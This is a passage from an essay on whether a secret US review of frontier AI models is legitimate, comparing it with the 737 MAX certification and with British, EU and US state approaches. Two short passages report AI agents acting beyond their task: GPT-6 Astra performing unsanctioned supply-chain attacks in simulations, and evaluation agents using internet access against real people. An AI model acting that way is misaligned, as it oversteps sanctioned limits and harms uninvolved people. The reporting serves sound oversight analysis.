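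Northfield knows about the delay at once. It may not know the score or the tasks, and without them it cannot point out that Osprey had memorized the answers. It can complain to the officials who made the request, to a friendly senator or to the press, as OpenAI did. But it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model, and the order provides no appeal. Northfield loses sales. The delay also hurts some of its customers, including hospitals that would have used Osprey to find weaknesses in their own networks, and they may never hear that officials caused it.

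Critics of drug regulation often argue that regulators are too cautious because the victims of a bad drug are easier to see than the patients who die waiting for a good one. Closed testing of AI models could instead make officials too lenient. The victims of a wrongly passed model would not know that it had been tested, while a company whose model was delayed would know exactly whom to lobby. Officials would still have some reason to be strict, because they would fear the president's anger after a famous attack. Outsiders have no way to count how many models are wrongly passed or wrongly delayed.

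### The Boeing 737 MAX

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of what can happen when a regulator and a company settle safety questions largely between themselves. The FAA must certify every new airliner, but it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's engineers, who act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's engineers did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, including work on MCAS, new flight software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down.

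MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing raised the maximum amount it could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Some of the FAA officials who had to decide on pilot training did not know about this change, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Airlines and pilots had not heard of the system, so they could not object to it.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing another 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so.

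Accountability came afterward, when a House committee obtained internal documents and published a long report in 2020. Congress also passed a law that tightened the FAA's control over delegated engineers. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Prosecutors charged nobody at the FAA and only one of the pilots, whom a jury acquitted.

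The comparison with frontier AI is limited because NSA testers do not work for the companies they test. Boeing's delegated engineers are closer to the auditors that AI developers will hire under the September accord. The FAA also had a statute, published safety standards and an inspector general, who had criticized its oversight of delegated approvals as early as 2015. None of these prevented the crashes, so adding forums to the AI review would not be enough unless those forums used their powers early.

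The aviation forums did have one advantage once they started to act, because a crashed airliner leaves wreckage and flight recorders, and international rules require a government to investigate a fatal crash. After an attack on a hospital, the most important evidence might be a developer's logs and a classified test score, and no independent investigator has a standing right to see both.

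## Legitimacy: what would give the evaluators a right to decide

An inspector general could confirm that the NSA had applied its threshold evenly to every developer and still not know whether the agency had any right to set that threshold. An evaluator has the right to decide, and is therefore legitimate, only if other people have reason to accept its decisions. Whether people actually accept those decisions is a separate question, since they may also go along out of fear or habit.

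The sociologist Max Weber called a government legitimate if the people under it believe in its right to rule. A poll can measure that belief, but not whether it is correct. If the NSA ran a careless test but publicized it cleverly, the public might trust the results without good reason.

Legality is different again, because it depends only on whether officials had the legal power they used and followed the required steps. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the approval of the UN Security Council, an independent commission judged the campaign "illegal but legitimate". Someone could defend the June directive against Anthropic in the same way, if the danger was as serious as officials believed but the export control statute did not cover it. The framework, by contrast, could be legal but illegitimate. Officials may need no new law to ask companies for help, but that does not entitle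 them to decide in private how much risk everyone else should bear.

### Input, output and throughput

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Decisions have input legitimacy if they reflect what the people want, expressed through participation, usually in elections, and output legitimacy if they solve the people's problems. Independent central banks depend heavily on output legitimacy. Voters do not choose interest rates, and a bank justifies its independence mainly by keeping inflation low.

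In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process between input and output. She judges a process by its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to the interests it affects. Outside the study of the European Union, scholars more often call this procedural legitimacy, as Schmidt and Matthew Wood note in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019).

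| Source of legitimacy | What an evaluator would need | The American review |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Authority from elected bodies, and some public influence over its aims | The president ordered it; Congress has not voted on it |
| Output | Tests that catch dangerous models and let harmless ones through | No published results from the classified benchmark |
| Throughput | Competent work, a hearing for those affected, reasons, and someone able to check | Some large developers commented on the framework; most people it affects cannot read it |

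Good results can partly make up for weak input, as they do for a central bank. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that throughput cannot replace input or output, but that legitimacy is impossible without it. Even an excellent consultation would not make up for a benchmark that missed dangerous models. But if one favoured company turned out to have seen the questions in advance, outsiders would have reason to doubt every other company's score too, even if the benchmark was good.

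### The case for deciding in private

Officials have made parts of a case for the closed arrangement but do not appear to have set it out in full. A strong version would have four premises:

1. Elected officials are responsible for national security.
2. Few people can judge how dangerous a frontier model is.
3. The danger is urgent, and a public process would take too long.
4. If the tests prevent serious attacks, the results justify the process.

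It would follow that officials may settle the criteria privately with the companies that understand the models.

The president is responsible for security, but the Center for American Progress points out that Trump campaigned on repealing Biden's executive order on AI, so voters can hardly have chosen this policy. A defender can reasonably reply that Mythos did not exist in 2024 and that voters elect people partly to deal with events nobody foresaw. But an election gives voters control only if they can later find out what the winner did.

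Dennis Thompson's "Democratic Secrecy" (1999) suggests reconciling the two by letting officials keep a policy secret as long as the decision to keep it secret is public. EO 14409 partly meets this condition for the benchmark, because anyone can read that the benchmark is classified and object. The framework meets it less well, because the order did not provide for keeping the framework secret, and officials claimed that the text was classified only after Protect Democracy had sued for it.

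Trump made a version of the argument from expertise when the companies signed the September accord, telling reporters that it was "very hard" for someone to come in and examine models that are "very complex", according to Duball. Academic work on evaluators partly supports this. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes considering first whether candidates are capable of developing a test, and then whether they are suitable. Conflicts of interest can make a very capable candidate unsuitable, so the skill of the NSA's testers does not settle whether the agency should be in charge.

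Technical skill is also a poor basis for deciding how much danger the public should accept. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that the acceptable level of harm from AI needs democratic deliberation, and that AI companies and safety organizations have taken over that decision. A threshold such as "45% of the tasks" may mean nothing to people who have not seen the tasks, but officials can describe in ordinary words what a model above the threshold could do, as UK AISI did for The Last Ones. A nurse does not need to know how a model steals passwords to have a sensible opinion on whether hospitals should get a month to prepare. The shortage of experts is therefore a good reason to have them do the testing, but a weak reason to let them set the threshold as well.

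The urgency was real in June, when officials believed they had hours rather than months to act. In an emergency, governments can act first and explain afterwards. Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in April 1861, while Congress was out of session, and publicly defended the decision to Congress that July. Officials have not given a comparable account of the framework. If the frequent arrival of new models counted as a permanent emergency, they would never have to give one.

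Secrecy probably doesn't make officials faster, either. The five senators who wrote to the administration in August argued that clear standards would strengthen national security and still let the government "act quickly when genuine risks arise" (U.S. Senate). The June dispute supports their argument, since officials and Anthropic spent hours on the phone without an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was.

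The White House has mostly defended the review by its purpose. O'Brien reported that, on the day of the order, it described the aim as securing critical infrastructure and strengthening the government's own cyber defences. The best support for this kind of argument comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate over people who would do better by following it than by relying on their own judgement. The fictitious developer Northfield does not want Osprey to help criminals, and it knows less about real attacks than the NSA does. If the agency's judgement is better, Northfield has good reason to defer to it. But neither Northfield nor anyone else outside the government has been able to check whether it is better.

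### The case against

Critics of the arrangement rely on three premises:

1. Officials owe their reasons to the people whom their decisions bind.
2. Nobody can judge results they cannot see.
3. The companies under evaluation helped write the test.

On this view, the evaluators have no right to decide until somebody independent can examine both their reasons and their results.

In "Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation" (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people who hold power over others must explain how they use it, because a community cannot otherwise tell whether they are using it properly. One objection is that a voluntary review formally binds nobody. Another is that governments do many things that affect people without explaining each one, and are not expected to disclose details such as naval patrol routes.

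The duty to explain a decision probably varies with the burden it places on people. A developer that officials ask to delay a model has the strongest claim to specific reasons. A hospital that might be attacked, or might have used the model to defend itself, has a claim to know what kind of danger the testers look for. The general public can reasonably expect an account of the policy, but not of every score.

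Officials can give reasons without negotiating in public. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues reported experiments in which people read about decisions in schools. Participants were more willing to accept a decision made behind closed doors if the decision-makers carefully justified it afterwards. Opening the whole process usually added nothing more. The experiments measured whether people accepted decisions, not whether the decision-makers had a right to make them, and schools are far from national security. Still, the results suggest that officials could have kept the August meetings private and gained a good deal of acceptance by publishing their reasons.

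The premise about unseen results is harder to answer. When the framework was finished, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" (AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*). Defenders can reply that the public's representatives can scrutinize them instead, since members of the intelligence committees may see classified results.

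An earlier NSA programme gives reason to doubt that this is enough. From 2006 the agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a secret court ruling, and the intelligence committees received briefings on it. After Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013, officials defended the agency's surveillance by saying that it had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body with access to classified files, then examined the phone records programme. It reported in January 2014 that it had found no case of a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The figure of 54 had also covered other surveillance, so officials had not necessarily invented it, but the claim looked much weaker once outsiders could press for details.

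The premise that the companies helped write the test goes further than the evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the framework, which describes how the review works, but no public account shows that they wrote the benchmark's tasks or chose its threshold. If they only helped with the procedure, their influence could still matter a great deal, but critics would have to show how they used it.

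### Regulatory capture

Critics of these evaluations fear regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries commonly acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture more narrowly, as regulation that an industry intentionally and repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. Carpenter argues that a claim of capture needs evidence of what the public interest required, of a shift in policy away from that and towards the industry, and of deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused the shift.

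Ordinary consultation can look much like capture from outside. Suppose Northfield tells officials that 60 days of testing is too long. If officials cut it to 30 because their testers only need three weeks, they have learned something useful from the company. If the testers need 60 days and officials cut it anyway to please the company, that is much closer to capture. The company gets the shorter test it asked for in both cases, so critics have to look at the officials' reasons.

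The best evidence that companies influenced the framework comes from Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which relays a Politico report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly sent the White House joint feedback on the draft, asking to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. An A/B test gives different versions of a product to different groups of people and compares how the versions perform.

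Nobody has published the details that would show whether the concession harmed the public. It probably does the public no harm if it lets a company try out small variations of models already on sale, but it could defeat much of the review's purpose if it lets thousands of customers use a new model before the review is over. The feedback was also joint, which strengthens the argument that the law on advisory committees applied.

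Industry may have influenced the order too. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump put off signing a broader version on 21 May, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, and other figures in the technology industry. The signed version had a review period of 30 days instead of 90. This is evidence that people in the industry intervened and that the order shifted in the industry's favour. But Trump gave a different reason, that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, and no one has shown that the public needed a 90-day review.

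It is unclear who gained from the reported exclusion of open models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles, or hurt them, if customers came to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

Some evidence points away from capture. In its proposal for federal rules, OpenAI asked for a stronger CAISI to be the government's main evaluator (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), but the order gave the central role to the NSA. Ten days later, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market. Harm to one company does not rule out capture, since its rivals might have benefited, but an industry in full control of its regulator would probably have avoided both outcomes.

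The public record shows that a few large companies had privileged access and that officials granted at least one of their requests, but not that policy moved away from the public interest. Outsiders could look for such a shift by comparing the draft, the companies' comments and the final text, but the government has not released any of them.

### Critics who want different things

Few of the framework's critics object to testing. The Democratic senator Mark Warner welcomed the order in June, then joined the August letter, which his office described as a challenge to "opaque standards" (Office of Sen. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). The Center for American Progress concedes that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to any president having sole power over releases.

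Some security specialists are also critical. Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini). Free-market critics worry more about the government's power over companies. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction" but called the NSA Director's discretion a "dangerous precedent". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy (Nolan). Lori Trahan, a Democratic House member, argued that oversight belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

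Several of these critics' organizations signed a joint letter, although the critics would probably never agree on an AI law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other groups sent it to Trump on 9 September. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right and the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left.

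The letter asks for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, and concedes that officials may have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this. It does not ask the government to end the review or make it compulsory. In Schmidt's terms, the signatories agree about throughput legitimacy and do not try to settle their other disagreements.

The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* criticizes the coalition for not engaging with the best argument for secrecy, that a published framework would show adversaries what the testers check. This is a little unfair, because the coalition concedes in its letter that some portions could stay secret, but it does not say which. It warns carefully about capture, claiming only that sharing the text with the largest companies may "enable" it. The coalition also predicts that secrecy will reduce public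 trust. That may be true, but it is a claim about public acceptance, and the signatories' argument that the government has a duty to publish does not depend on it.

OpenAI, one of the companies that commented on the draft, has endorsed much the same principle. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said in June that safety frameworks should come from "democratic institutions", with technical expertise and "broad stakeholder input".

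### Whom the public trusts

Americans generally prefer independent experts to either the government or the companies. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which people could name more than one suitable tester. Two polls from June 2026 asked about related choices. AIPI, a think tank that favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *AI Toplines* (2026). Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a week after the directive against Anthropic.

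| Question | Answers | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Who should test AI systems for safety before release? | Independent experts 72%, the government 48%, each company 37% | Vigers and Lall |
| Should government review be required or voluntary? | Required 65%, voluntary 22% | AIPI |
| Who should lead on safety standards? | The government 62%, companies 24% | AIPI |
| Whom do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe? | The government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% | Verasight |
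| Should companies have to publish safety-test results? | Support 89%, oppose 11% | Verasight |

None of these questions was about secret testing by a security agency, and all three polls came before officials finished the framework. The 89% support for publication is probably too high, because respondents seem to have had no way to answer "not sure". More than half gave that answer to the question about Anthropic, where it was an option.

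Later polls show the same pattern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86% of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. People agree less about who should monitor the companies. In August, Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* found that 18% of adults would give the job to a coalition of industry leaders, compared with 29% of people who use AI every day.

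Trust also changes with who is in power. By February 2026, Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the earlier pattern, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). An evaluator's right to decide is unlikely to have changed with these opinions.

General confidence in institutions shows even more clearly why acceptance cannot settle whether evaluators have a right to decide. In June, Gallup (2026) found that 61% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, compared with 27% for the presidency, 20% for large technology companies and 9% for Congress. The NSA belongs to the Department of War, so some of that confidence might extend to its tests, but public confidence in the military does not mean that it should write the laws.

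### A perfect secret and an honest failure

Suppose that for ten years the NSA's benchmark flags every model above its threshold and none below it. The criteria and scores stay secret, and no serious AI-enabled attack takes place.

Judged by its results, the benchmark could not do better. However, outsiders would see only ten uneventful years, and they would see the same if the benchmark were useless and the models had never been very dangerous. The results would justify the evaluators' decisions, but outsiders would have no reason to believe this. An independent inspector with access to the scores could fix much of this problem without publishing them.

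Even if everyone knew that the benchmark was perfect, people could still object to the threshold, because accuracy cannot show where it ought to be. A lower threshold would have kept useful models from hospitals for longer, and a higher one would have exposed hospitals to more attacks.

The officials would also hold a power they could misuse at any time. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people who depend on someone's goodwill are unfree even if that person always treats them well. Not every philosopher accepts this. Someone who cares only about results could reasonably regard ten years without abuse as enough, but they could only know there had been none if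 somebody had checked.

Now suppose Congress authorizes a civilian agency to test frontier models. The agency publishes its method and threshold, answers all public comments, and keeps only the test items secret. Osprey passes, but two months later criminals use it to shut down a hospital with a kind of attack that no one had thought to include in the test.

The agency made a bad decision, but it had the right to decide. People give courts and parliaments a similar right when they accept verdicts and laws they think are mistaken. The hospital could still demand changes, and it would know what to ask for because the published method would show which attacks the test had left out.

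The agency would lose that right if it failed repeatedly. If it missed three more dangerous models and refused to change its method, its public hearings would be a poor reason to keep trusting it. A legitimate process earns an evaluator some patience after a mistake, on the understanding that it will learn from it. The agency would have a weaker claim to that patience if a commenter had warned it about the hospital attack before Osprey came out, but at least everyone could read the warning and the agency's answer.

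## How Britain, the European Union and US states set their criteria

No government yet runs an evaluator with both statutory backing and a published threshold, like the imaginary civilian agency. Britain's testing body publishes a good deal but has no legal powers. The European Union has a statute with heavy fines, but companies do most of the testing and much of the evidence stays confidential. California and New York make developers publish safety criteria but let them choose the criteria.

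| | Britain | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | UK AISI, for its own tests | Legislators set the duties, independent experts wrote a code, and each developer sets its own risk thresholds | Legislators set the duties, and each developer writes its own criteria |
| Authority | Ministers' decision and developers' consent | The AI Act | State statutes |
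| What the public sees | Results and methods that UK AISI chooses to publish | The Act, the code and some summaries of company documents | Developers' criteria and release reports, with redactions |
| Who can object | Anyone, informally | Developers, in court | Anyone, informally; developers, in court |
| What follows a bad result | UK AISI tells the developer | Officials can demand changes, restrict the model or impose fines | A fine, if the developer broke its own criteria |

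### Britain tests by consent

UK AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It depends on a separate arrangement with each developer. UK AISI's blog describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind from December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026 that includes tests of high-risk capabilities. The government has published general memoranda of understanding with some of these companies, but it has apparently not published the terms on which any of them supplies an unreleased model.

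In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is also withholding the American framework. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. The request may explain why UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before the model's release, since Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied.

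A senior American official said that "they're American companies" and that the government wanted its own systems secure before partners got the models. That is a fair argument for testing first, but the policy also kept new American models from the government tester most likely to publish its findings.

The White House then reversed its decision, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI had gone 17 days without assured access, and the June export directive had already cut it off from Anthropic's models once. A tester that relies on developers' consent can therefore lose access to a model even when its developer is willing to share it.

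### From private results to named models

For its first two years, UK AISI was more closed than its recent reports suggest. In May 2024 it published results for five models but identified them only by colours. By December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 models, and it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies". The *Frontier AI Trends Report* was UK AISI's first public analysis of the trends in those tests.

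In 2026 it published much more about individual models. Its latest report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), came out on 1 December and describes a new cyber range called Zero Energy. Unlike The Last Ones, whose designers planted a chain of flaws for models to find, Zero Energy has no planted way in, and its builders reviewed its security as a careful company would. Both Astra models broke into it with their safeguards switched off. This is more worrying than Mythos's success in April, which gave little evidence about networks that someone had tried to secure.

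UK AISI has also published findings that a developer would probably prefer to keep quiet. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested whether the model would attack targets outside its task during a cyber evaluation simulated entirely by other AI models. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or a supplier that the target trusts. The US government also tested the model, but the only public information about that test is Greg Brockman's statement that officials asked for no changes.

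In August UK AISI also disclosed a failure of its own: AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people and organizations. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, and on 1 October *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) described the changes: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests and a review of how the tests are designed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work. This is better than silence, but UK AISI chose what to disclose about its own mistake and decided for itself, with another government body's help, when it was safe to resume.

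Outsiders can also use many of UK AISI's methods. In 2024 it released Inspect, a free program that runs tests on a model and records the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it. More tools followed in 2026, including one that helps testers check what an agent did and another that determines when a test has run long enough. In July an international network of ten members, including Britain, the EU and the United States, completed its first guide to good evaluation practice (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). American officials helped to publish this general advice while keeping their own framework secret.

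But UK AISI does not have to publish any of its results, and it needs the goodwill of the companies whose models it criticizes. Outsiders cannot tell how many bad results it has kept private, or whether a developer has ever asked it to keep one private. Anyone can request its records under Britain's freedom of information law, but officials can refuse on grounds of national security or commercial interests if those outweigh the public interest in disclosure.

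### A British law that has not arrived

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour won the election, but Britain still has no such law. On 12 October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for example on how organizations report serious AI incidents and near misses. It did not promise UK AISI a legal right to test models. On the same day, the institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to develop good practice with industry.

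In November, the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the House of Commons identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). The first is that nobody has defined which harms are acceptable or where the thresholds lie. The committee also found that the government lacks statutory powers to access models and to restrict or halt their deployment. It concluded that a government "accountable to Parliament", informed by researchers and industry, must decide which risks society should accept.

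The committee took evidence from witnesses and published its conclusions. By convention, ministers reply to such a report within about two months. No congressional committee appears to have examined the American framework this thoroughly in public. The British MPs had an easier task because they could read much of what they were judging.

### What the EU requires of the largest models

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act became law in 2024 after more than three years of public negotiation. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching that threshold. The developer can argue that its model doesn't carry systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can add models below the threshold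 that it considers dangerous.

Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by simulating attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers of models already on sale then have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU can publish this threshold more safely than the NSA could publish its test items, because a developer can usually get below it only by using less computing power, which tends to make a weaker model. The drawback is that the threshold measures computing power rather than danger. A small model trained mostly on hacking could be more dangerous than a large general-purpose one, yet the presumption would not cover the small model.

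The figure also determines only which models the Act covers. The Act does not specify which tests a developer should run or how dangerous a model may be. Legislators called for a voluntary code of practice to cover both. A developer can show that it is obeying the Act by following the code, but one that refuses has to show this some other way.

### How the code of practice was written

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, opened the drafting to anyone with a relevant interest. Almost 1,000 participants joined the first meeting in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the work in four groups. They published drafts in November, December and March, took comments on each, and delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

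In April 2025, two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected that developers had attended special workshops with the experts in charge, while most other participants had fewer chances to speak. The Act itself gives companies a stronger role. It lets the AI Office invite developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society groups and academics "may support the process". Developers had more to explain because they would have to carry out the tests, but the workshops also gave them a good opportunity to argue for weaker tests.

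Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained in March that the latest draft made it optional to assess some risks, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They could make this complaint because they could compare the drafts. Daniel Carpenter's test for regulatory capture requires this kind of evidence, which critics of the American framework do not have. Even here, the drafts did not show what each company had asked for in private, so outsiders could more easily see that the text had changed than why it had changed.

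The finished code's safety and security chapter names four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer must define levels of risk based on what a model can do and decide which levels are acceptable. The developer sends these criteria to the AI Office with a report on each model, but has to publish only summaries, and only where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risk. The code was drafted in a fairly open process and its text is public, but it describes how to set thresholds and leaves each company to set its own.

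Most leading American developers signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

### The AI Office's new powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. According to the law-firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* reports that the Commission can also fine a company for refusing a request for information, and that its powers cover any company offering a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

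Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to show compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of member states, and when it requests access it must give the developer its legal basis and reasons. It can use outside experts. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which is an advantage over EO 14409. They do not need the AI Office's permission before they release a model.

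The legal power could also be harder to use than it looks. If the US government barred foreign nationals from using an American model, as it did in June, the developer could not lawfully show the model to European officials. It would probably have to withdraw the model from Europe to avoid breaking either government's rules.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget too small and recommended having at least 160 people supervise these models by 2030.

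The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on the original date, although recent amendments to the Act delayed other rules. The amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

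The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and public security when they disclose information. The public has no right to see what the AI Office finds when it tests a model. Anyone can ask the Commission for documents, but it can refuse to protect a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. Although the law governing these tests is public, the AI Office does not appear to have published any test results under its new powers so far.

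### California and New York let developers choose

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The law leaves the main criterion to each developer, whose framework must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

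If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, defends this approach on the grounds that companies hold much of the expertise and legislators do not yet know enough to write detailed rules. On this view, SB 53 is partly a way to collect evidence for better laws later.

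The weakness of SB 53 is that a company with strict, precise thresholds is easier to fine than one with vague thresholds. A cautious lawyer at the fictitious developer Northfield might advise the company to promise "appropriate" testing and leave out the numbers. Public criticism could discourage this, since anyone can compare competitors' frameworks, but the law sets no minimum level of safety that every framework must meet.

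Developers can redact a framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Officials have given a similar description of the American framework only because Protect Democracy sued for it. SB 53 also covers risks from models that a developer uses only internally, which EO 14409 does not clearly cover. Developers' reports to the state on serious incidents are more secret, because the law exempts them from California's public records act, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (DWT (2025)).

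Legislators had considered a stronger bill. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that they dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue limit from $100 million "to address opposition concerns". They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Companies got much of what they wanted, as they may have with the American framework, but California's changes are public.

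New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments bring the Act close to California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to write, follow and publish a framework. The final Act does not require third-party audits, but developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

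New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act, a power that California gave up. The department could use it to demand more detail about thresholds. New York agencies normally have to publish proposed rules and take comments on them, so anyone could object before the requirement took effect.

Illinois brought back the audit requirement in a similar law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first law to require an independent audit every year. The audits start on 1 January 2028, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that auditors will check whether companies follow their own standards. An auditor could therefore approve a company that follows a weak framework.

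The federal government may still try to override these laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so officials need a court or Congress to do it. Neither appears to have overridden any of the three laws. In November, Singer and colleagues were still advising California on how to carry out SB 53.

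### The same result under each system

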